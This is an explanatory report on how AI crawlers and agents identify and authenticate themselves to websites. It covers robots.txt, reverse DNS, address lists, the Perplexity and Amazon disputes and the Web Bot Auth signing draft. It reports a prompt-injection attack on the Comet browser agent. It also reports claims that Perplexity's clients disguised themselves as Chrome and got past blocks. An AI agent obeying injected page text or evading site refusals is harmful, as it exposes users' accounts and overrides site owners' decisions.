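# How AI agents prove who they are to websites, mail servers and phone networks

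## How a website, a mail server or a phone company learns who is contacting it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model decides what to do next on a website, in a mailbox or on a phone line, on behalf of a person or a company. It might fill in a checkout form, email a stranger, or call a restaurant to book a table. The company that runs the agent is called the operator, and whoever gives it instructions is called the user. The recipient of a request, email or call may want to know about both, since a shop, for example, can have an agreement with the operator but still not want to deal with a particular user.

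The web, email and the telephone network long predate AI agents, and on all three the party making contact largely supplies its own name. Receivers have since added checks. Some websites now verify a signature on each request, under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth. Mail servers run tests called SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and phone companies sign calling numbers under a system called STIR/SHAKEN.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

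Websites receive more varied automated traffic than mail servers or phone networks do. A crawler fetches many pages on its operator's schedule, with no user waiting for them. OpenAI runs GPTBot, which collects pages that may be used to train its models, and OAI-SearchBot, which finds sites for ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI documents them separately so that a site owner can allow one and refuse the other in robots.txt, a text file that lists the automated clients a site wants to stay away. The file can't block a crawler, so each operator decides whether to obey it.

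A fetcher loads a page because a user has just asked for something that needs it. When someone asks ChatGPT about a news story, for example, a client called ChatGPT-User may fetch the article. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch, and OpenAI says much the same about ChatGPT-User. A site owner who has blocked a company's crawlers in robots.txt may therefore still get visits from its fetchers.

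An agent in a cloud browser uses a full browser on its operator's servers to read pages, click links and fill in forms. Google introduced the name Google-Agent for its own agents of this kind in March 2026, according to Google's *Changelog*. Their requests come from Google's data centres, from internet addresses that Google publishes.

An agent on the user's own device operates the user's existing browser. Cloudflare (2026), which relays and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web's domains, gives the example of Gemini or Claude operating Chrome. The agent's requests normally go through the user's home or office connection and carry the browser's usual description of itself, plus the user's login if they are logged in to the site. The website therefore has very little information to distinguish the agent from the person.

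Cloudflare draws the categories differently. It groups chat fetchers with browser agents, because both act for somebody who is often waiting for the result, and it lists Googlebot, Google's main crawler, under both search and training. For proving a name, though, it matters a good deal where the software runs. An operator can keep a key secret on servers it controls, but this is much harder on a user's laptop, where the owner can look for the key.

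### How much web traffic is automated

The figure people repeated most in 2026 was that machines make 57.4% of requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) gave this figure in September, but PPC Land, the marketing trade site that published the explainer, elsewhere attributes it to Cloudflare's measurements for the seven days ending 5 June.

The 57.4% figure is a share of requests for HTML, the documents that give web pages their basic structure. Cloudflare gives a request a score from 1 to 99. According to its *Bot scores*, 1 means the company is quite certain that the request was automated, and 99 that it came from a human. For the public statistics, Cloudflare's *Bot classes* counts requests that score below 30 as bots and the rest as human. The 57.4% is therefore based on Cloudflare's guesses, most of which are presumably right.

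When all requests are counted, people are again in the majority. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a compilation of Cloudflare's data by the firm TechnologyChecker, puts bots at 35.49% of all requests from July to September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. This is the more recent of the two measurements. Much of the gap between them is probably because a person's browser follows each HTML document with requests for images, scripts and fonts, which many crawlers don't request.

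Small changes in how traffic is classified affect the measured share of bots. On one Thursday in late September, that share rose by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker's analyst suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, which seems right, since habits in unrelated countries rarely change on the same day.

The claim that bots overtook humans in June 2026 is even more doubtful. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes that date to Cloudflare, but also cites a claim by the security company Thales that it happened in 2023. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's review of 2025 already showed humans making only 43.5% of HTML requests. The remaining 56.5% is within one percentage point of the figure that made news in summer 2026.

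Cloudflare, Thales and HUMAN Security, whose figures appear in the same articles, all sell bot filtering and benefit when those figures are high. That is a reason to check their headlines against their definitions, though not a reason to think the measurements false. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" and that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. But the company's public chart, on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, covers requests for HTML pages, and agents account for little of the automated traffic. According to TechnologyChecker's compilation, training made up 47.62% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare sorted by purpose in the third quarter of 2026, and actions for users made up 3.66%.

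Agent traffic is nevertheless growing quickly. Osmonbekov reports that HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% rise in one year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms, though so large a percentage mostly reflects how little of this traffic there was at the start. Nobody knows how many agents go uncounted, because an agent on a user's laptop that behaves enough like its owner to score 30 is counted as human.

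### What arrives before any check

A web request carries a user-agent string, a line of free text in which the client names itself. The term "user agent" predates AI agents by decades and refers to any program that fetches web pages. Every ordinary browser sends such a string too. The string Google lists for the mobile version of Google-Agent describes a Nexus 5X, a phone from 2015, although the agent runs in a data centre. A popular browser's string is also weak evidence that a visitor is human. In June 2026, according to TechnologyChecker, 78.6% of bot traffic had a user-agent string naming Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human traffic.

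| Network | What the receiver sees | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | User-agent string | compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0 | The client writes it |
| Web | Internet address | 203.0.113.7 | The connection itself |
| Email | From line | The IESG, iesg-secretary@ietf.org | The sender writes it |
| Email | Address of the delivering server | 4.156.85.76 | The receiving server records it |
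| Phone | Calling number | 202-555-0143 | The caller's equipment or phone company supplies it |

The web address and phone number in the table are invented. The email entries come from a real message, IETF's *WG Action* (2025), in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, announced a working group on Web Bot Auth. Its From line names the IESG, the task force's steering group. The receiving server itself recorded the IP address that connected to it, but a reader can't tell from that address alone whether it belongs to the task force.

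An internet address is harder to fake than a line of text, because the website sends its reply to that address and a client that gave a false one would ordinarily never get the page. But an address doesn't reliably identify who is using it. Cloud providers share their address ranges among many tenants and reassign them over time, as Rijo points out, so the next customer to rent a machine may get the previous customer's address.

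Spoofing means presenting another party's name, address or number as one's own. PPC Land warns that a website that trusts the user-agent string alone will admit any scraper whose author types "GPTBot" into its requests. A fraudster can just as easily write a bank's address in an email's From line, and some business phone systems let the caller choose which number the recipient sees. Spoofing harms honest operators as well as receivers. When an impostor floods a site with requests under a crawler's name, the site's owner blames the crawler. The IETF announcement says both sides want protection against impersonation and damage to reputation.

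### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Identification means giving a name. The sender of a request with ChatGPT-User in its user-agent string has identified itself, whether or not the name is true. Authentication means proving that the name is true. Authorisation is the receiver's decision about what the named party may do, so proving a name does not by itself grant access. At a hotel, a guest gives a surname (identification) and shows a passport (authentication), and the clerk then hands over the key to one room only (authorisation).

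People often confuse proving an agent's identity with giving it permission to enter a site, and until recently Cloudflare's products combined the two. The company keeps a list of "Verified" bots, and its default settings used to let all of them through. In July 2026 Cloudflare changed this, so a Verified bot now gets in only if the site admits its category. The company also announced that from 15 September, on domains new to its network, it would by default block agents and training crawlers from pages that carry advertisements but admit search crawlers. Verified status still depends partly on conduct, because an operator must also show that it does not abuse its access, and Cloudflare refuses the status to any bot that reproduces a site's content in full.

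The working group's charter, as given in the IETF announcement, covers the authentication of automated clients, including AI agents. It expressly excludes authenticating the end user, and it also excludes reputation and any vocabulary for describing what a bot intends. A ticket seller that successfully checks a signed request would therefore learn which company's agent sent it, but not which of that company's millions of users the agent is acting for or how many seats that user wants.

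### How a signature proves a name

An agent can prove its name with a public-key signature. Its operator makes a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and publishes the public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but at realistic key sizes nobody can use it to make one. Passwords are simpler, but an agent that visits a million websites would need a million of them, and any site that learned a password could use it to impersonate the agent.

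A small example of RSA, an old scheme still common in email, shows how this is possible. An operator multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. It then uses the primes to work out two exponents, 3 and 7. If you raise a whole number below 33 to one exponent and then raise the result to the other, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, you get the original number back. The operator publishes 33 and the exponent 3 as its public key and keeps the exponent 7 secret.

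Suppose the operator's agent is sending a request to a shop. A public formula, called a hash, converts the text of the request into a number, say 4. To sign the request, the operator raises 4 to the power of its private number, 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which the agent sends with the request.

The verifier, which is either the shop or a company that filters traffic for it, runs the same hash on the request and gets 4. It then raises the signature, 16, to the public power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The two numbers match, which they would not if somebody had altered the request on the way so that it hashed to 5. Anyone can find the prime factors of 33 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows a practical way to factor. Real hashes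 are also much longer, so searching for a second request with the same hash is hopeless.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that the public key belongs to the operator. An impostor can make a key pair too, for example with 55 and 3 as the public key and 27 as the private one. The impostor writes a request in the operator's name that also hashes to 4, signs it to get 49, and encloses the public key. The verifier cubes 49, divides by 55, and finds a remainder of 4. The check succeeds, but it shows only that the sender holds the private key that goes with the enclosed public key.

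The verifier must therefore get the public key from a source that it has reason to connect with the name and that an impostor cannot write to. Signed web requests and signed email use the operator's internet domain, on the assumption that only the domain's owner can publish there. Phone companies use certificates, in which an approved authority vouches for the key. In each case, the proof is only as reliable as the source of the key. Even with a reliable source, a thief who copies the private key can produce signatures that pass the check. A key from a domain also ties the request only to whoever controls that domain, so the verifier must still work out whether the domain belongs to the company it has in mind or to someone who registered a similar spelling.

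Even with a sound key from the right place, a verifier can be fooled by replay, in which someone resends a validly signed message in a setting its signer did not intend. The attacker needs no key and does not change the message. In the example, anyone who gets hold of the request and its 16 can send both to the shop again, and the signature will still pass the check because 16 cubed still leaves 4. Signers defend against this by including the intended recipient's name in what they sign, so that other recipients can reject a copy, and an expiry time, so that a copy soon becomes invalid. They can also include a single-use number, but that helps only if the verifier keeps a record of the numbers it has already seen. These remedies suit web requests better than email. A web request can expire within a minute without causing problems, whereas an email may wait in a queue for days or pass through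 a legitimate forwarding service.

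## Perplexity's crawlers and shopping browser: user-agent strings, address lists and reverse DNS

Before anyone proposed signing web requests, website owners could check an automated visitor in two ways, by reading the name in its user-agent string and by looking up the internet address it came from. Together, these checks can confirm that a crawler is genuine if it gives its real name and uses an address its operator has published.

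Two companies have accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine and makes a web browser called Comet, of disguising its software as Chrome. Cloudflare said in August 2025 that Perplexity was crawling websites under a false identity. Amazon sued Perplexity three months later, alleging that Comet's AI agent was shopping in customers' accounts without identifying itself.

### The name in a user-agent string

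OpenAI's training crawler sends a string that begins like this:

`Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4`

Only "GPTBot/1.4", a name and a version number, identifies the client. The address of a web page about the crawler follows it. The text before it is left over from old competition between browsers. Many websites searched the string for a browser's name and withheld features from browsers they didn't recognise, so the makers of new browsers copied older names into their own strings. Chrome's string still contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari", as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains.

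A site that wants to recognise GPTBot should search for "GPTBot" anywhere in the user-agent string, which is the method given in *GPTBot*, a page by the web analytics company DataFast. A filter that looks for the whole of the old string would now miss the crawler, because OpenAI has moved it from version 1.3 to 1.4. A search for "Chrome" would wrongly match OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, whose string starts with everything Chrome sends from a Mac and ends with the crawler's name.

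AI developers use separate names for separate jobs. The table shows the main ones, with Perplexity's taken from Cloudflare's *Bot reference*.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Google-Extended (in robots.txt only) | None listed |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Googlebot | PerplexityBot |
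| Loading a page for a user | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Several fetchers | Perplexity-User |
| Browsing from the operator's servers | None listed | Claude-Agent | Google-Agent | None listed |

OpenAI also runs OAI-AdsBot, which visits pages that advertisers submit to ChatGPT. Site owners can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep pages out of Google's AI training. No requests arrive under that name, and Googlebot still fetches the pages for search.

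### How robots.txt uses the names

Site owners had used robots.txt for nearly three decades when it became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*. The file consists of groups of rules, each of which starts with the name of a client:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
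Disallow: /account/
```

A crawler that follows the standard obeys only the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. GPTBot must stay away from this whole site, and ClaudeBot, which has no group of its own, must avoid only the pages under /account/. OAI-SearchBot may fetch everything, including /account/, because its own group replaces the general one.

Anthropic lets sites use robots.txt to refuse Claude-User as well as its crawlers, whereas Google and OpenAI reserve the right to fetch a page for a user even if the file disallows it. Anthropic also accepts a "Crawl-delay" line, which isn't part of the standard, from sites that want its crawlers to slow down. Since 30 October 2026 it has recognised a general "no AI training" signal, based on an IETF draft, but a rule that names ClaudeBot overrides the signal, whether the rule allows or disallows the crawler.

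Robots.txt can't block anyone, so a site owner who wants to enforce a refusal needs a firewall rule, such as one that rejects any request whose user-agent string contains "GPTBot". That rule stops the real GPTBot and any other crawler using its name, but not a crawler whose programmer replaces "GPTBot" with "Chrome".

### Looking up Googlebot's address in reverse

The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. It also has a reverse section, in which whoever controls a block of addresses can attach a hostname to each one. Google gives Googlebot's machines hostnames that contain their addresses and mostly end in googlebot.com. Suppose a request that names Googlebot arrives from 66.249.66.1. The site can check it in three steps:

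1. It asks the DNS which hostname goes with 66.249.66.1, and gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. It checks that this hostname ends in .googlebot.com.
3. It asks the DNS which address goes with the hostname, and gets 66.249.66.1, the address it started from.

Engineers call this forward-confirmed reverse DNS. The last step is needed because whoever controls the address supplies the first answer. An impostor who controls 203.0.113.7 can give it the hostname crawl-203-0-113-7.googlebot.com and pass the first two steps. But only Google can create entries under googlebot.com, so the site's final lookup finds no address for that hostname and the check fails.

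In the second step, the site must check that the hostname ends in ".googlebot.com", including the first dot. If it looks for "googlebot.com" anywhere in the hostname, the owner of example.net can create googlebot.com.example.net and make both lookups agree. If it leaves out the first dot, somebody else could register notgooglebot.com and pass the check.

Even a correct reverse DNS lookup may identify only the company that owns the machines. The hostnames of Google's user-triggered fetchers end in google.com if Google owns the fetcher, or in gae.googleusercontent.com if one of its users does. Google also gives hostnames under googleusercontent.com to machines that its cloud customers rent. A site that trusts every hostname under googleusercontent.com will therefore admit any scraper running on one of those rented machines.

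### Checking an address against a published list

OpenAI's crawler documentation gives no hostname pattern, so a site can check GPTBot against a list of addresses instead. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its clients. According to PPC Land, the GPTBot list held 21 address ranges in August 2026, most of them belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

DataFast gives 132.196.86.0/24 and 172.182.202.0/25 as sample ranges. An IPv4 address is 32 binary digits long, and the number after the slash is how many leading digits every address in the range shares. A /24 leaves eight digits free, which makes 256 addresses, from 132.196.86.0 to 132.196.86.255. A /25 leaves seven, which makes 128, from 172.182.202.0 to 172.182.202.127. A request with GPTBot in its user-agent string therefore passes if it comes from 172.182.202.77 but fails if it comes from 172.182.202.200, unless another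 range on the list covers that address.

This is quicker than two DNS lookups for each new visitor, but it depends on OpenAI keeping the file up to date and on the site fetching it regularly. In August 2026 the GPTBot file still had a creation date of 30 October 2025. OpenAI may have had no changes to make. But if it had started crawling from a new range without adding it to the file, sites that relied on the list would have blocked the real GPTBot. If it had given up a range without removing it, the next Azure customer to get those addresses could have passed as GPTBot by copying its user-agent string. OpenAI had no address list for OAI-AdsBot when it first documented that crawler, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s Crawler Docs Now List OAI-AdsBot For ChatGPT Ads*, but it has since published one.

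Anthropic publishes a list of addresses so that sites can recognise its crawlers, but it advises against blocking those addresses. A blocked crawler can't read the site's robots.txt, so its operator never learns that the site owner has opted out.

Shared addresses cause a different problem. Some companies rent cloud browsers to many AI developers at once, and requests from those browsers come from the rental company's address, regardless of which developer is using them.

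Researchers can also use an address list to measure impersonation. They count the requests that name GPTBot over some period and calculate what share came from outside OpenAI's published ranges. That share will be too high if the list is out of date, because genuine visits from unlisted addresses count as fakes. It is also a poor guide to other sites, since impostors presumably choose names that their targets are likely to let in. The method can't detect a real AI crawler that has stopped using its own name, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, because nobody checks a visitor calling itself Chrome against OpenAI's list.

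### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewall rules were working, then set a trap, which it described in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

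It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have discovered. It put content on them, disallowed all automated clients in robots.txt, and added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity questions about the domains, and the answers described their content in detail.

Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second client requested the page with the user-agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac. This client used IP addresses that weren't on Perplexity's published list, and when it was blocked, it switched between addresses and between different companies' networks. When Cloudflare blocked the second client too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites, which suggests that the second client had been supplying the detail.

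Cloudflare put the declared traffic at 20 to 25 million requests a day and the undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million, spread over tens of thousands of domains. By those figures, between about a ninth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests carried a false user-agent string.

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, which disallowed it, and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the rule from robots.txt and served a block page instead. ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other client tried in its place. The robots.txt result might be different today, given OpenAI's current policy on ChatGPT-User. The block-page result matters more here, because ChatGPT-User did not try again under another identity after being refused under its own name.

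Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of Verified bots and gave all its customers, including those on free plans, a rule to block the undeclared client. Cloudflare's bot-scoring system had already classed that client's requests as automated, and the client had failed Cloudflare's challenges for suspicious visitors. Using Chrome's user-agent string had therefore worked only against rules that matched Perplexity's name.

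The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report* quotes two answers from Perplexity. In one, Perplexity said that Cloudflare had the wrong company and that the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a firm that rents out cloud browsers for AI agents, whose service Perplexity used only "occasionally". This objection to the request count is plausible. Cloudflare counted requests across tens of thousands of domains using a fingerprint, a set of technical traits that it took to be Perplexity's. BrowserBase's other customers would have had the same traits if they were using identical browsers.

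This objection is much weaker against the test on the new domains. Perplexity's answers included content from those pages, so somebody must have fetched it for Perplexity. If BrowserBase fetched it, this was presumably one of the times Perplexity was using BrowserBase.

Perplexity also said that it wasn't crawling, because its agents act only when a user makes a specific request and fetch only what that request needs. This is consistent with Cloudflare's test, in which each visit followed a question that Cloudflare had typed. It is also a reasonable justification for ignoring robots.txt, as Google's fetchers do. But Google's fetchers identify themselves, so a site can still block them. Acting for a user doesn't explain why a client that had just been refused as Perplexity returned identifying itself as Chrome.

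Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the dispute. A month earlier it had begun to block AI crawlers by default and to let websites charge them for access, and a crawler that gives a false name avoids both the block and the charge. This is a reason to treat Cloudflare's estimate of the volume with caution, but the test was simple enough for anyone with a new domain and a Perplexity account to repeat at the time. Cloudflare predicted that the behaviour would change as soon as it published its findings.

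### An agent in the customer's own browser

Comet presents websites with a harder problem. Perplexity built it on Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome also uses, and added an AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The browser on the user's computer does the clicking and typing.

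Perplexity's servers take part in every step but apparently never contact Amazon, according to Educated Guesswork. As with any agent on a user's own device, the requests come from the customer's machine and carry the customer's login cookies, small pieces of data that let a site recognise someone who has logged in. The agent needs these cookies because purchases have to go through the customer's account.

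| What the site receives | A person using Chrome | Comet's Assistant | GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Chrome's | Chrome's, according to Amazon | GPTBot's |
| Internet address | The customer's connection | The customer's connection | In a range that OpenAI publishes |
| Login cookies | The customer's | The customer's | None |

Neither address check helps a website tell the Assistant from the customer. A reverse lookup leads to the customer's internet provider either way, and Perplexity can't publish a list of its customers' home IP addresses. Blocking the address would block the customer as well as the agent.

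That leaves the user-agent string, and Perplexity chose to send Chrome's. Amazon calls this a disguise, but Educated Guesswork points out that other browsers do the same. Vivaldi, which is also built on Chromium, mostly sends Chrome's string, and Brave often does, because some websites still needlessly serve worse or broken pages to browsers they don't recognise.

Even an accurate user-agent string would have given Amazon less information than it wanted. If Comet named itself in every request, Amazon would know which browser the customer was using, but not whether the customer or the Assistant had pressed the "buy" button. To show that, Comet would have to change its string whenever the Assistant took over, or mark the Assistant's requests in some other way. Amazon would also have to trust Perplexity to identify those requests accurately. A signature on each request could replace that trust,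 but only if Perplexity agreed to sign.

Amazon detected Comet's agent in the summer of 2025, so the agent's behaviour or technical traits must have differed from a human shopper's. Companies that detect agents this way have to keep looking for new differences, because the developer can remove the old ones in an update.

### What Amazon and Perplexity said about Comet

Amazon and Perplexity had argued about shopping agents before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. According to Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity stopped when Amazon objected, and agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

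Amazon noticed Comet's agent in early August 2025 and told Perplexity that its conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier.

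If that account is right, it is the most damaging fact for Perplexity in the case. Comet may have used Chrome's string from the start so that web pages would display properly, but that can't explain an update that defeated a new barrier within a day. Perplexity also declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

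Amazon cited safety as its reason for wanting Comet to identify itself. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page and the AI model treats it as an instruction. Researchers at Brave demonstrated this with Comet. When a user asked it to summarise a Reddit page, hidden instructions on the page led it to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. Kaba wrote that Amazon needed to know which visitors were agents to watch for such dangers, and complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option.

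Perplexity answered that customers' passwords stay on their own computers and never reach its servers. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity also accused Amazon of being more interested in showing people ads than in making shopping easier. An agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display, and Amazon has its own shopping assistants, Rufus and Buy For Me.

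Amazon can't set rules for agents it can't recognise. But an agent that identifies itself to a shop that wants to exclude it will be shut out, while a competitor that hides its identity gets in. Perplexity therefore had little to gain from identifying the Assistant unless Amazon was willing to admit it.

### The rulings in Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop.

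On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found that Amazon would probably win, because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity to enter customers' accounts and the customers' permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it before then, so Comet never had to stop operating on Amazon, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

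Perplexity's main argument on appeal was that its users, and not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group, made much the same argument in its own brief. Amazon's lawyer replied that if a customer asked the Assistant to buy a pack of twelve and someone then cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping would stop. If the customer were really the one doing it, the lawyer argued, it would continue.

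Educated Guesswork finds this unconvincing. Perplexity runs its AI model on its own servers for commercial reasons, but it could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, and the shopping would then continue even with the connection to Perplexity's servers cut. Amazon would probably still object. Educated Guesswork also makes a point against Perplexity: a company that controls a browser could send it to websites for the company's own purposes, without any request from the user, so traffic from a customer's computer doesn't prove that the customer is directing it.

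The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law applies to a person who gains access, and the judges decided that this person was the customer. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary customers into criminals for using an agent. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

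The decision depended on who was using Amazon's computers, so it didn't establish that an agent may call itself Chrome. The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and the evidence they had seen, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does to help its users. He thinks the maker will count as the one accessing the site once that help passes some point, which nobody has yet defined.

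Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had disregarded both the district court's findings of fact and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

In a footnote to the August opinion, the judges wrote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with its customers. Amazon soon used those terms against Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. It began to block Muse on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

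The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that it, too, relies on contract law rather than hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. That could matter a good deal, because a ruling based on particular facts loses much of its force if those facts were wrong. In late September 2026, the injunction was gone and the suit was continuing in the district court. It is unclear whether that court had ruled on the new complaint by December.

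## Web Bot Auth: how an agent signs a web request

With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs each web request, and the website checks the signature with a public key that the agent's operator publishes on the web. The signature is stronger evidence of identity than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, or an internet address, which identifies at most the owner of the machine. The check doesn't involve the internet address, so an operator can move its agents to another cloud provider without telling anyone.

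Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing chosen parts of a web request or response. According to Rijo, the method became a standard, RFC 9421, in February 2024. RFC 9421 doesn't specify which parts a bot should sign or where a website should look for the bot's key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) fills in those details. It is the IETF working group's draft of September 2026, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google.

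Today, a site owner looks for a bot in the site's logs by searching for an IP address and a user-agent string. Meunier and Major want to give the owner a name to search for instead, one that the site can verify. They also want this to work when the bot's operator and the website have never dealt with each other, which rules out passwords.

### Choosing what to sign

An agent that wants a page from example.com first has to decide which parts of its request to sign. The draft uses these names for them:

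| Component | What it covers | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | The domain, such as example.com | Yes, unless the agent signs `@target-uri` |
| `signature-agent` | The address where the operator publishes its keys | Yes |
| `@method` | The action, such as GET (fetch a page) or POST (submit a form) | No |
| `@path` | The page, without the query string that may follow it | No |
| `@query-param` | One item in the query string | No |
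| `@target-uri` | The whole address, including the query string | Only if the agent doesn't sign `@authority` |
| `content-digest` | A hash of the request's body, such as the contents of a form | No |

A signature that covers the whole address fails if a server between the agent and the website reorders the query string. Some servers do this, for example to make better use of stored copies of pages. Signing each item in the query string separately avoids the problem.

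Meunier and Major made signing the body optional because most automated requests are GETs, and because an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory to hash it before sending. This is sensible for crawlers but less suitable for an AI agent that fills in a checkout form, since the delivery address is in the body and the minimum signature doesn't protect it.

### Building the signature base

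The agent next assembles the text it will sign, called the signature base. The draft includes several test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs, so that programmers can check their software. In one of them, an agent whose operator publishes its keys at signature-agent.test sends a request to example.com. Its signature base has three lines. The first gives the domain the agent is contacting:

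```
"@authority": example.com
```

If someone sends a copy of the signature to example.org, the verifier there will put its own domain in this line, and the signature won't match.

The second line tells the verifier where to find the operator's keys:

```
"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"
```

The Signature-Agent header can hold several such addresses because more than one program may sign a request. This one is labelled `agent2`. Signing the address stops anyone from replacing it with another operator's.

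The last line lists the components the agent has signed, in order, and then a series of settings:

```
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2");created=1735689600; ...
```

The full line has six settings:

| Setting | Value in the test vector | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `created` | 1735689600 | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970: midnight UTC on 1 January 2025 |
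| `keyid` | poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U | The key's thumbprint, a hash of the public key |
| `alg` | ed25519 | The signature scheme |
| `expires` | 4889289600 | When the signature stops being valid: 8 December 2124 |
| `nonce` | 88 characters, starting n9p433xm | A random value for a single use |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | The signature's purpose, so that a verifier can ignore signatures made for something else |

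The draft makes the `alg` and `nonce` parameters optional and requires the other four. A real agent should not copy the example's expiry date, which is about a century away so that programmers can keep using it.

### Signing with Ed25519

Ed25519 does the same job as RSA with much shorter keys. It uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get another point on it. Everyone starts from the same public point, B. The operator picks a secret number, say 5, adds five copies of B, and publishes the result, 5B, as its public key. Anyone could find the 5 from 5B by trying small numbers, but real secret numbers have more than 70 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the public key.

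To sign, the agent's software generates a fresh secret number, say 3, and calculates 3B. It hashes 3B, the public key and the signature base together to get another number, say 2. It multiplies this by the private key, 5, and adds the fresh number, which gives 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. The signature is the point 3B and the number 13. The fresh number hides the private key. Without it, the signature would contain 2 × 5 = 10, and anyone could divide that by 2 to get the private key.

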